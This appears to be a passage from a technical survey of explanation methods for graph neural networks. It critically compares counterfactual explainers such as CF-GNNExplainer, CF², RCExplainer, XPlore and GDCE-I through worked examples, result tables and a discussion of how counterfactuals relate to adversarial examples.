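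1. The first part of the network counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier predicts 1 for violet and 0 for green.

The predictions are all correct, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node. The part that selects the explanation also makes the decision, and the selected node only passes on the result. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution achieves the lowest possible loss in five popular designs.

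The problem also occurs in ordinary training. The test for it is to add parts of the original graph back to the explanation and check whether the prediction changes, which amounts to testing the prime implicant condition on a sample. On the red-and-blue task, the network SMGNN was 98.9% accurate, but the test rejected 86.8% of its explanations, many of which were green or violet nodes. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, and the test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On MUTAG, another network, GSAT, often highlighted individual atoms instead of functional groups, and the test rejected 64.5%.

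GSAT mostly avoided this failure on the image task, where it highlighted the digits themselves and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned the networks to give small explanations, which may make the failure more common. Their test can also reject a faithful explanation if the partly restored graph is unlike anything in the training data.

A built-in explanation can also change when the same network processes it again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. Down-weighting some edges changes the embeddings of the nodes around them, and the network computes its edge scores from those embeddings. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of motif edges stayed mostly stable while those of some irrelevant edges shifted. Tai and colleagues therefore reduce each edge's score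 m⁽¹⁾ according to how much it differs from the second score m⁽²⁾:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.2 falls to 0.32, below an edge that scores 0.7 both times. This adjustment improved the explanations and required about 4–6% more computation, but it does not solve the problem of encoded answers. If the network from the red-and-blue example processes the green node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes and selects green again, so the explanation is perfectly stable.

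Azzolin and colleagues point out that similar failures occur in concept bottleneck models, though they did not test the graph designs described here. The graph concept bottleneck layer is partly protected because its training ties each concept score to a particular subtree. The Concept Encoder Module, Subgraph Concept Networks and Concept Graph Convolutions have no such training target. Their early layers could predict the label and encode it in a concept value, and the user would then name that concept after whatever the drawings happened to have in common.

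## Counterfactuals made by deleting edges

A counterfactual explainer tests each change to the graph on the trained network itself, so it needs no surrogate or special architecture. Deleting edges is the simplest change, but it has problems that a toy network can illustrate.

Suppose the network averages the features of a node and its neighbours. It predicts class 1 if the mean is at least 0.5, and class 0 otherwise. One node has a feature of 0, and its three neighbours have features of 1, 1 and 0:

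| Deleted edges | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 |
| Edge to the first 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Edge to the second 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Edge to the 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Edges to one 1 and to the 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1 |

Deleting the edge to either neighbour with value 1 changes the class, so this node has two minimal counterfactuals of the same size. Showing only one of them suggests that one neighbour matters and the other doesn't, although the network treats both alike. Deleting another edge can also restore the original class, as in the last row. An explainer therefore can't rule out a set of edges just because deleting a larger set that contains it leaves the class unchanged.

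Some nodes have no counterfactual of this kind. If a node and all its neighbours have a feature of 0, the mean stays at 0 however many edges the explainer deletes. Only a new edge or a changed feature could move the node to class 1.

### How CF-GNNExplainer searches

CF-GNNExplainer looks for a matrix P of 0s and 1s, the same size as the adjacency matrix A, and multiplies the two entry by entry:

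$$\bar A = P\odot A$$

A 0 in P deletes an edge that exists in A. P can't create an edge, because the product is 0 wherever A is 0. The method never deletes a node's connection to itself, so the node's own features always count. It also recomputes the number of neighbours after each deletion, as in the toy example, where the denominator fell from 4 to 3.

Gradient descent can't adjust 0s and 1s directly, so the method works on a matrix of real numbers, P̂. It passes each entry through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, and keeps the edge if the result is at least 0.5. Every entry starts at 1, where the sigmoid gives 0.73, so the search begins with the full graph. An edge is deleted when its entry falls below 0. Lucic and colleagues describe the entries of P̂ as lying between 0 and 1, but in that range the method could never delete an edge.

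The loss has a prediction term and a distance term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbf{1}\big[f(\bar v)=y\big]\cdot\log p_y(\bar v)+\beta\,d(v,\bar v)$$

The class that the network f originally predicted for node v is y, and v̄ is the same node after d edges are deleted. The network gives y the probability p_y for v̄. While the prediction is unchanged, lowering the loss means lowering p_y. The prediction term is −0.11 when p_y is 0.9 and −0.51 when it is 0.6. Once the predicted class changes, this term becomes 0 and only the distance term remains, so minimizing the loss favors restoring edges.

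The loss therefore jumps up when the search finds a counterfactual, so the lowest loss may not correspond to one. To handle this, CF-GNNExplainer tests the thresholded matrix on the original network at every step and stores the smallest set of deletions that has changed the prediction so far. In the experiments, it ran for 500 steps per node with β = 0.5. Unlike GNNExplainer, it doesn't require the user to choose the size of the explanation.

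The stored flip isn't always the smallest possible. In the toy example, the two edges to 1s start with equal entries and receive equal gradients (assuming the probability of class 1 rises smoothly with the mean). Both entries fall below 0 at the same step, so the method deletes two edges, although deleting one would be enough. The distance term then restores both together.

### Results and baselines

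Lucic and colleagues compared the method with random deletion and with deleting every edge around the node. Random deletion draws the entries of P̂ between −1 and 1, which removes about half the edges, and keeps the smallest flip from repeated tries. Accuracy in the table is the share of explanations that delete only motif edges, counted over nodes that the network places in a motif:

| Dataset | Method | Predictions not flipped | Edges deleted | Accuracy |
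|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 21% | 2.09 | 0.94 |
| | Random | 0% | 4.70 | 0.63 |
| | All edges around the node | 46% | 2.11 | No flips in motifs |
| Tree-Grid | CF-GNNExplainer | 7% | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| | Random | 0% | 9.06 | 0.77 |
| | All edges around the node | 61% | 2.27 | No flips in motifs |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 39% | 2.39 | 0.96 |
| | Random | 0% | 503.31 | 0.17 |
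| | All edges around the node | 21% | 10.56 | 0.99 |

Random deletion achieves perfect validity, the share of inputs with a successful flip, but its explanations are far too large to read on BA-Shapes. This result shows that every node in these datasets has at least one counterfactual by deletion, so CF-GNNExplainer's search failed to find one that existed for the 21%, 7% and 39% of nodes it missed.

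Deleting every edge around the node achieves higher validity and accuracy than CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, but it requires about four times as many deletions. On the two tree datasets, it never flips the prediction for a node in a motif. This is probably because nodes in these datasets have no informative features, so the network must make the same prediction for every isolated node. If that prediction is "in a cycle", isolating a node can flip the prediction only if the network had placed the node in the tree. Consistent with this, the baseline left 46% of nodes unflipped in Tree-Cycles, where about 41% belong to cycles, and 61% in Tree-Grid, where about 58% belong to grids.

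The comparison omits the obvious baseline of trying every deletion of one or two edges. The average neighbourhood in Tree-Cycles has 19 edges, so there are 19 single deletions and 171 pairs. Testing all 190 takes fewer runs of the network than CF-GNNExplainer's 500 steps, and it would be certain to find any counterfactual of one or two edges. An average neighbourhood has about 600 such deletions in Tree-Grid and more than 600,000 in BA-Shapes, so the gradient search is clearly worth having only in BA-Shapes.

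Other studies have reproduced the method's accuracy more closely than its validity. In the *GNNX-BENCH* retest (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), between 91.5% and 100% of the deleted edges belonged to motifs, but the method flipped only 50% of predictions on Tree-Cycles, against 79% in the original study. The share flipped was 49% in *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) and 39% in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026).

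Lucic and colleagues write that the method works with any GNN, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not produce usable results on two networks with attention. They trace the problem to the softmax that turns attention scores into weights for the neighbours. For a neighbour with weight a, the gradient reaching its entry in P̂ contains the factor a(1 − a). With ten similar neighbours, each weight is about 0.1 and the factor is about 0.09, so the entries barely change. The problem gets worse as the number of neighbours grows.

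### CF² asks for sufficiency as well

A counterfactual can be too small to be informative. If a network calls a molecule mutagenic because of nitrobenzene, a nitro group on a carbon ring, breaking a few of its bonds may change the prediction. Those bonds alone don't tell a chemist what the pattern was. A factual explanation has the opposite weakness, since it may include the whole of nitrobenzene along with irrelevant rings. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, therefore look for a single mask M that meets both conditions:

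$$\arg\max_c P(c\mid A\odot M)=\hat y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_c P(c\mid A-A\odot M)\neq\hat y$$

The selected edges must keep the prediction ŷ on their own, and the rest of the graph must not. Their method, CF², can apply a similar mask F to the node features. It minimises

$$\lVert M\rVert_1+\lVert F\rVert_1+\lambda\big(\alpha L_f+(1-\alpha)L_c\big)$$

The first two terms keep the explanation small. L_f is zero when the selected part gives ŷ a probability at least 0.5 higher than the runner-up class. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2 and L_f is 0.3. L_c is zero when the remainder gives the runner-up a probability at least 0.5 higher than ŷ. The weight α balances sufficiency against necessity, and λ sets how much both count relative to the explanation's size.

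An explanation can be both sufficient and necessary without being unique. In the toy example, the edge to the first 1 is sufficient, because keeping it alone gives a mean of 0.5. It is also necessary, because deleting it gives 0.33. The same is true of the edge to the second 1.

Tan and colleagues measured how often the explanations were necessary (deleting them changes the prediction) and sufficient (keeping only them preserves it). Higher is better in both cases:

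| Dataset | GNNExplainer: necessary | Sufficient | CF-GNNExplainer: necessary | Sufficient | CF²: necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 72.2% | 45.6% | 75.3% | 41.1% | 76.7% | 68.2% |
| Tree-Cycles | 100% | 59.7% | 100% | 31.9% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Mutagenicity, filtered | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 7.5% | 97.4% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 92.1% | 62.2% | 97.1% | 31.4% | 100% | 63.8% |
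| CiteSeer, edges only | 66.7% | 90.1% | 69.5% | 82.0% | 71.0% | 94.5% |

CF-GNNExplainer's explanations were sufficient for only 7.5% of the filtered Mutagenicity molecules, which supports the criticism that a counterfactual alone omits most of the pattern. CF-GNNExplainer's explanations included 39% of the edges in the dataset's known motif, compared with 89% for CF².

The set-up partly explains the results for CF², though. The filter kept only mutagens that contain nitrobenzene and non-mutagens that lack it, which removed 2,036 of the 4,337 molecules and left a dataset in which the presence of nitrobenzene determines every label. On NCI1, which Tan and colleagues did not filter, CF² selected an average of 17.7 edges from molecules that have about 32. Deleting more than half of a molecule's bonds changes it drastically, so a perfect necessity score is not surprising. CF-GNNExplainer reached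 97.1% with an average of 7.75 edges.

Kosan and colleagues ranked the methods differently. They set α to 0, so CF² optimised only necessity. It left 76% of predictions unflipped on Tree-Cycles and 99% on Tree-Grid, compared with 50% and 9% for CF-GNNExplainer. It flipped more predictions only on BA-Shapes, where it left 25% unflipped compared with 37%. They suggest that the size penalty dominated the loss, in which case changing α has little effect. But setting α to 0 also removes the sufficiency objective, which distinguishes CF² from CF-GNNExplainer. Tan and colleagues used 0.6 and had already found that either extreme gave worse explanations than the values in between.

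### RCExplainer learns from many graphs at once

CF-GNNExplainer and CF² solve a separate optimisation problem for every input, so each explanation may depend on accidental details of that graph. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) introduces RCExplainer, a method designed to give explanations that stay the same when noise slightly alters the graph. It starts from the network's decision boundaries between classes.

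The method applies to networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. In such a network, flat boundaries divide the space of graph embeddings into regions, and all graphs in one region get the same prediction. RCExplainer finds these boundaries and trains an explainer on them in four steps:

1. It takes a sample of training graphs. For each one, it computes the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores, which gives one boundary of the form w·x + b = 0.
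2. For each class, it picks a few boundaries that together enclose as many graphs of that class as possible and as few others as possible. It sets those graphs aside and repeats until every graph has a region.
3. As in PGExplainer, a small network gives each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation.
4. Training adjusts this small network so that the selected edges stay inside the graph's region and the remaining edges fall outside it.

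Let Bᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, whose sign shows which side of boundary i an embedding x lies on. With x for the whole graph, x_S for the selected edges and x_R for the rest, the two main terms of the loss are

$$L_{\text{same}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\big(-B_i(x)\,B_i(x_S)\big),\qquad L_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\,\sigma\big(B_i(x)\,B_i(x_R)\big)$$

where m is the number of boundaries and σ is the sigmoid. Suppose B is 2 for the whole graph. If the remaining edges give −1, they lie on the other side and L_opp is 0.12. If they give +1, it is 0.88. The full loss also includes GNNExplainer's two penalties, on size and on values between 0 and 1.

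L_same covers all the region's boundaries, but L_opp requires the graph to cross only one, since crossing any boundary takes it out of the region. Leaving the region doesn't guarantee a new prediction, because a class can have several regions.

Bajaj and colleagues measured fidelity as the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the explanation, so higher is better. RCExplainer had the best fidelity on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BA-2Motifs at every explanation size they tried. To test robustness, they added noise to the features and edges without changing the prediction, then checked whether the explainer still ranked the same eight edges highest. RCExplainer again did best, although PGExplainer came close on Mutagenicity. A version trained without the boundaries was clearly worse on fidelity, and on robustness for BA-2Motifs and NCI1. Once trained, RCExplainer needs about 0.01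 seconds per molecule, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer.

The boundaries can also show what separates this class from one particular other class. Bajaj and colleagues built a dataset with three classes in which every graph has two motifs and each pair of classes shares one. When they trained on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 alone, RCExplainer selected the motif that class 2 lacks. With the boundary between classes 1 and 3, it selected the other motif.

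High fidelity did not translate into many flips when Kosan and colleagues tested the method on whole graphs, again with CF² set to necessity only:

| Dataset | RCExplainer: not flipped | Edges deleted | CF²: not flipped | Edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 40% | 1.1 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 40% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.8 |
| IMDB-Binary | 72% | 1.0 | 81% | 8.6 |
| ogbg-molhiv (activity against HIV) | 90% | 1.0 | 96% | 10.5 |
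| AIDS | 91% | 1.0 | 98% | 5.3 |
| Proteins | 96% | 1.0 | 100% | None |

RCExplainer does better than the other method on all six datasets, but on three of them it fails for at least 90% of graphs. Part of the gap with the original results may arise because Bajaj and colleagues computed fidelity only for positive examples, such as mutagenic molecules, where deleting edges can destroy the pattern behind the prediction. A harmless molecule may be harmless because it lacks a nitro group, which deleting edges cannot add.

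Kosan and colleagues also ran several explainers three times on the same network with different random seeds, this time for factual explanations of ten edges. On Mutagenicity, the overlap between two runs (intersection over union) was about 0.47 for GNNExplainer and 0.71 to 0.75 for RCExplainer. GNNExplainer's explanations changed but their quality did not, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that several equally good explanations exist. Sharing information across graphs makes an explainer more consistent across runs, but it doesn't make the other explanations less valid.

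Stability under random noise is also weaker than stability under every possible change. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a type of explanation that must remain both factual and counterfactual whichever k pairs of nodes someone connects or disconnects. They prove that even verifying such an explanation can be computationally intractable in general, though it is easy in some restricted cases.

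### Adversarial examples under another name?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Methods for producing adversarial examples, like counterfactual methods, search for a small change that alters the prediction. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reports that some researchers therefore regard the two as the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call them formally equivalent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent. If counterfactuals are adversarial examples, a deleted edge may expose a weakness in the network near one input and reveal little about what the network normally relies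 on.

Lucic and colleagues reply that the intent is different, since an attack is meant to fool the model and an explanation is meant to help people understand it. That is true, but either could produce the same altered graph. Lucic and colleagues also say that attacks on graphs typically aim to degrade overall performance instead of changing the prediction for one node. But Zhang and colleagues define attacks on a single target node, and they ran an attack called Nettack alongside the explainers on the same task.

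The stronger reply is that 94% to 96% of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations for motif nodes deleted only motif edges. If the method merely exploited weak spots, there would be no reason to expect it to favor those edges. On BA-Shapes, so few of the available edges belong to the house motif that this result would be very unlikely by chance.

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by how close the altered input must be to the original and by how the new prediction relates to the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only needs a different prediction. For example, when CF-GNNExplainer deletes an edge from a six-node cycle, a node that was in the cycle no longer is, so its new prediction, "not in a cycle", is correct. The altered graph is therefore a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

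Deleting edges can't create a cycle, so if the network correctly placed a node in the tree, any flip to "in a cycle" is a mistake. Such flips must be common in Tree-Cycles, because random deletion flipped every node and CF-GNNExplainer flipped 79% of them, although only about 41% are in cycles. Judged by the true label, a large share of CF-GNNExplainer's counterfactuals on this dataset are adversarial examples. The accuracy score excludes them because it covers only nodes that the network places in a motif.

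Real data makes the reply harder still to apply. Lucic and colleagues note that no real dataset for node classification comes with known correct explanations, so they could not compute accuracy on one. In the Cora citation network, the label is a paper's subject, and deleting a citation doesn't change what the paper is about. Whenever the network had the subject right, a flip is therefore a misclassification. Zhang and colleagues in fact score explainers and attacks by the same number, the share of flipped predictions, which they call the misclassification rate. With at most five edits per node, the results on two citation networks were:

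| Method | Cora: flipped | Edits | ogbn-arxiv: flipped | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 49% | 1.70 | 45% | 1.56 |
| CF² | 40% | 2.66 | 42% | 2.85 |
| Nettack | 53% | 5.00 | 86% | 5.00 |

The explainers need fewer edits than the Nettack attack, and they only delete edges, while most of Nettack's edits add them. These differences make the explainers' output easier to read, but they don't make the new prediction any more correct.

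A misclassified counterfactual can still be informative. If removing one citation changes a paper's predicted subject, the network's output depended on that citation, and a person can look up the cited paper and judge whether the dependence is reasonable. This is harder to judge for the faint pixel noise in a typical adversarial image. Browne and Swift likewise argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in the meaning of what changes, not in the procedure. A single flip can't show that the network relies on similar citations elsewhere.

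Deleting a bond can also split a molecule into disconnected pieces, as with the nitro group cut from its ring. Kosan and colleagues found that counterfactual molecules deviated structurally from the originals and concluded that current methods often suggest infeasible changes. The network's prediction for such a graph may be weak evidence of how it handles real compounds.

When a dataset has no known motifs, researchers can use the necessity and sufficiency scores proposed by Tan and colleagues. Their paper combines the two into one score and tests it on the three datasets with known motifs, where it ranked the explainers in the same order as a score based on the correct edges. Each ranking covered only four explainers, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. The necessity score can't resolve the present objection, because every successful attack by deletion is "necessary" by definition.

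Sufficiency is a better check, because an edge whose deletion only exposes a weak spot in the model need not support the original prediction by itself. On NCI1, only 31.4% of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations passed. On CiteSeer, 82.0% passed, but the input still includes the words of each paper, which may be enough for the prediction without any citations.

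## Counterfactuals that also add edges or change features

Deleting edges from a tree can never create a cycle, so if a classifier separates trees from graphs with cycles, an explainer can change some of its predictions only by adding an edge. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) measured the effect on a dataset of such graphs. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, flipped 50.0% of the predictions, while a method that could also add edges flipped 99.7%.

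In a medical example from Villia and colleagues, a classifier uses a network of known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. Deleting edges can only show which known interactions this prediction depends on. Adding an edge might show that the classifier would predict a hypersensitivity reaction if drug A also interacted with drug C. Because such networks are incomplete, a doctor whose patient already takes C has a reason to look into that interaction.

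Other counterfactuals change node features but keep the edges. For example, replacing one carbon in a benzene ring with nitrogen gives pyridine, so the molecule no longer contains a benzene ring, although every atom in the ring keeps its neighbours.

Allowing edge additions and feature changes makes the search much larger. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has 25 possible single deletions. Allowing additions too raises the number of single edits to 276, one for each pair of atoms. For two edits, the number rises from 300 to 37,950. Changes to atom and bond types increase the number further, and many of the resulting graphs are not possible molecules.

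### What makes a counterfactual plausible

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data. An implausible one is of little use to a chemist, and it is often an out-of-distribution graph, for which the network's output may say little about its normal behaviour. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations*, write the goal as

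$$G^*=\arg\max_{G'}\;P_{cf}\big(G'\mid G,\ f(G),\ \neg f(G)\big)$$

where P_cf is the distribution of valid counterfactuals for the graph G, f(G) is its predicted class and ¬f(G) is any other class. Nobody knows this distribution, so researchers check plausibility indirectly, and they do so in different ways.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) tests whether the chemistry software RDKit accepts the altered molecule. RDKit rejects a carbon with five bonds, for example. De Sanctis and colleagues compare embeddings of the original and altered graphs. *CLEAR* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) considers whether the change respects cause and effect. Suppose a model predicts whether a research team will win a grant, and more collaboration within a team also improves its culture. A counterfactual that adds collaborations but leaves the culture unchanged describes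 a team that is unlikely to exist.

### Generators that learn what real graphs look like

MEG (Numeroso and Bacciu, 2021) uses chemical rules instead of learning plausibility from data. It edits molecules using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each edit must respect valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that MEG needs retraining for every molecule and that its chemical rules make it hard to use outside chemistry.

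CLEAR learns from the data with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each graph into a short code and build a graph from it. The encoder receives the original graph and the desired class y\*, and produces a distribution Q over codes Z. The decoder takes a code drawn from Q and returns new node features and a probability for every possible edge, including those that the original lacks. Sampling from these probabilities gives the counterfactual G′. Both networks train on the loss

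$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[d(G,G')+\alpha\,\ell(f(G'),y^*)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(Z\mid G,S,y^*)\,\Vert\,P(Z\mid S,y^*)\big)$$

The first term keeps G′ close to G, and the second penalises predictions other than y\*. The KL term keeps Q close to P, a distribution of codes learned for the desired class. S is an extra observed variable that helps the model separate causes that would otherwise look the same.

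On ogbg-molhiv, CLEAR reached the desired class 98% of the time, against 54% for CF-GNNExplainer and 49% for MEG. It took 0.01 seconds per graph, while the other two took more than 20. Its counterfactuals satisfied the chosen causal relation in 64% to 73% of cases across three datasets, and no other method exceeded 53%. However, Ma and colleagues simulated the labels and causal relations for the two real datasets. On the third, the relation requires one part of the graph to gain edges when the other loses them. Methods that only delete edges cannot satisfy it, so the comparison there partly measures the ability to add edges.

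RSGG-CE, by Prado-Romero and colleagues, trains a generator network against a discriminator network. The generator proposes changes to graphs of one class, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the results from real graphs of the other class. The generator produces a number between −1 and 1 for every pair of nodes and adds it to the adjacency matrix. An existing edge with a change of −0.9 gets a probability of 0.1, and a missing edge with a change of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.8.

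To explain a new graph, RSGG-CE samples the existing edges first. It then samples the missing edges one at a time and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. This order favours deletions when they are enough. On 500 graphs with and without cycles, RSGG-CE changed the class of 88.5%, compared with 53.0% for the next best method, MEG. It made 11 edits on average, compared with 28 for CF² and 62 for CLEAR. This is still far more than the task requires, because the graphs had at most three separate cycles, so three deletions are enough to remove them, and adding one edge to a tree creates a cycle.

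*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a discrete denoising diffusion model, which corrupts a graph over many steps by randomly changing its edges. A network learns to reconstruct a clean graph from the noisy one. During training, a distribution loss keeps the reconstructed graph close to the data, and a counterfactual loss pushes it out of the original class. According to Bechtoldt and Bender, the method handles only the presence or absence of edges, not atom or bond types. It also counts a prediction as flipped while the edges still have fractional weights, and the prediction may change back once they are rounded to 0 or 1.

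GIST, from Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci's *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability* (2025), searches in the opposite direction, starting from a graph already beyond the decision boundary and working back towards the original. As it does so, it tries to match the original's spectrum, a set of numbers calculated from the graph's connections that summarises its overall structure. GIST improved validity by 7.6% and fidelity by 45.5% on eight benchmarks. The paper does not prove that the graph stays in the new class as it moves back.

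### Adding edges by gradient descent

XPlore, the method in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, needs no trained generator. It modifies CF-GNNExplainer's edge mask P. Because the mask multiplies the adjacency matrix A to give the altered matrix Â, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_{ij}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat A_{ij}}\,A_{ij}$$

For a missing edge, Aᵢⱼ is 0 and the gradient vanishes, however much the edge would help to change the prediction. XPlore instead copies A into P and multiplies it by a matrix of 1s, so every pair of nodes receives a gradient. The search then works as follows:

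1. Add a little random noise to P.
2. Round P to 0s and 1s, and run the classifier on the resulting graph.
3. If the prediction has changed, store the graph if it is the closest counterfactual so far.
4. Adjust P by gradient descent and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so step 4 calculates the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Roughly, an edge changes when its effect on the prediction loss outweighs the penalty β for an edit. With β = 0.5, a missing edge with a gradient of −0.8 is worth adding, but one with a gradient of −0.3 is not.

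The published description of XPlore gives two versions of the rounding step. In the main text, the entries go through a sigmoid before rounding, so any entry of at least 0 counts as an edge. Missing edges start at 0 plus noise, so about half of them would be present from the start. In the appendix, the entries are rounded directly at 0.5, which leaves the original graph intact. XPlore's changes in Bechtoldt and Bender's tests were small enough to suggest the appendix version.

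XPlore also multiplies the node features by adjustable numbers, so a feature of 0 stays at 0. This is the same flaw that XPlore removes for edges. Suppose (1, 0) stands for carbon and (0, 1) for nitrogen. XPlore can turn carbon into (1.7, 0) or (0, 0), neither of which represents a real atom, but it can't turn carbon into nitrogen.

The flaw matters because feature changes account for much of XPlore's success on real data. The table gives validity with each type of change:

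| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer (deletions) | XPlore, edges only | XPlore, edges and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| BBBP | 22.3% | 38.9% | 79.8% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

XPlore had the best or tied-best validity on 17 of 18 datasets. However, the baseline results look suspicious because CF-GNNExplainer and CF² had the same validity, to two decimal places, on 14 of the 18. Two different searches are unlikely to succeed equally often unless they return much the same graphs, perhaps ones with nearly all the edges deleted. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to how well these methods work when properly tuned.

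Using ten embedding methods to measure similarity, De Sanctis and colleagues found that XPlore's counterfactuals were more similar to the original graphs than those from competing methods that made about as many edits. They acknowledge that some of XPlore's counterfactuals still exploit the classifier's behaviour on out-of-distribution graphs.

ATEX-CF, by Zhang, Khan and colleagues, explains node classifications with counterfactuals that each combine edge deletions with edges that an adversarial attack would add. Using these attack edges makes it harder to answer the objection that counterfactuals are only adversarial examples.

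### Replaying the noise of the original graph

Bechtoldt and Bender's method, GDCE-I, can change atoms, bond types and connections together. It uses a diffusion model trained on the dataset, with the class that the classifier predicts for each graph as an additional input. The model can then denoise a graph towards either class. At each step, it calculates the probability of every atom or bond type with and without the class y, and exaggerates the difference:

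$$p=p(\cdot\mid G^t)+s\,\big[p(\cdot\mid G^t,y)-p(\cdot\mid G^t)\big]$$

Gᵗ is the noisy graph at step t, and s sets the strength of the guidance. If nitrogen has a probability of 0.2 without conditioning on the class and 0.3 with it, s = 3 raises the probability to 0.5.

Generating a graph this way involves chance at every atom and bond, so simply switching the class could produce an unrelated molecule. GDCE-I therefore records the random noise that reproduces the original. It relies on a standard way of drawing a random type, which adds noise gₖ to the logarithm of each probability pₖ and picks the largest total:

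$$\arg\max_k\,(\log p_k+g_k)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Corrupt the original graph step by step and store each intermediate graph.
2. Go back through the stored graphs under the original class. For each atom and bond, calculate noise values that make the model choose exactly the stored type.
3. Denoise again with the same noise values, but under the target class.
4. Start from a slightly corrupted graph. If the classifier's prediction does not change, try again from a more corrupted one.

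Suppose that at one position, the model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.7 and carbon 0.3, and the recorded noise is 0.2 for nitrogen and 0.5 for carbon. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.16 for nitrogen and −0.70 for carbon, so the atom is nitrogen, which has the higher total. If the target class lowers nitrogen's probability to 0.6, the totals are −0.31 and −0.42, and the atom stays the same. If it lowers nitrogen's probability to 0.4, the totals are −0.72 and −0.01, and the atom becomes carbon. Atoms change only at positions where the target class shifts the probabilities enough to change which total is higher.

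To detect adversarial flips, Bechtoldt and Bender trained a second classifier independently to imitate the first, and checked whether it changed its prediction too. A flip that exploits an accident of the first network's weights should not affect the second. These are the results on Mutagenicity, with all methods explaining the same classifier:

| Method | Flipped | Second classifier also flipped | Both flipped and RDKit accepts | Edge edits as a share of original edges |
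|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 60% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% | 40% |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% | 39% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% | 34% |

More than a third of XPlore's flips did not transfer to the second classifier, and few of the rest were possible molecules. The transfer test is not conclusive, because two networks trained on the same data can share a weakness. RDKit's check is also a weak test of plausibility, since disconnected fragments can still obey the rules of valence. CF² passed it about half the time after deleting 60% of the bonds.

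GDCE-I clearly did best, but not because of the recorded noise. Without it, the same diffusion model flipped 100% of predictions, 87.6% of flips transferred, and slightly more of each molecule stayed unchanged. The recorded noise makes edits smaller at any given level of corruption, but the search then has to start from a more heavily corrupted graph, typically at step 51 instead of step 11, which cancels the advantage. The improvement over the other methods seems to come from the diffusion model and the gradual search.

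The edits are sizable too. A typical molecule in this dataset has about 31 bonds, so a 34% change means adding or deleting roughly ten of them. GDCE-I also replaced about one atom in nine.

In a test on 116 molecules with a nitro group attached to a benzene ring, GDCE-I flipped the prediction for 115, and 93.0% of the counterfactuals altered this pattern. One moved the nitro group away from the ring, and another replaced it with SO₂. Bechtoldt and Bender take this as evidence that the method recognises the toxic group. But the pattern contains nine bonds, and deleting even five bonds at random from a molecule with 31 would remove at least one of those nine about 84% of the time.

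The results on the Benzene dataset are more convincing. Its label records whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, so one can check whether a new prediction is correct. Among the counterfactuals that RDKit accepted, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring as predicted. Three-quarters of all flips changed no connections, often because a nitrogen had replaced a carbon in the ring, as in pyridine. However, only 28.6% of attempts gave an acceptable molecule that also flipped both classifiers.

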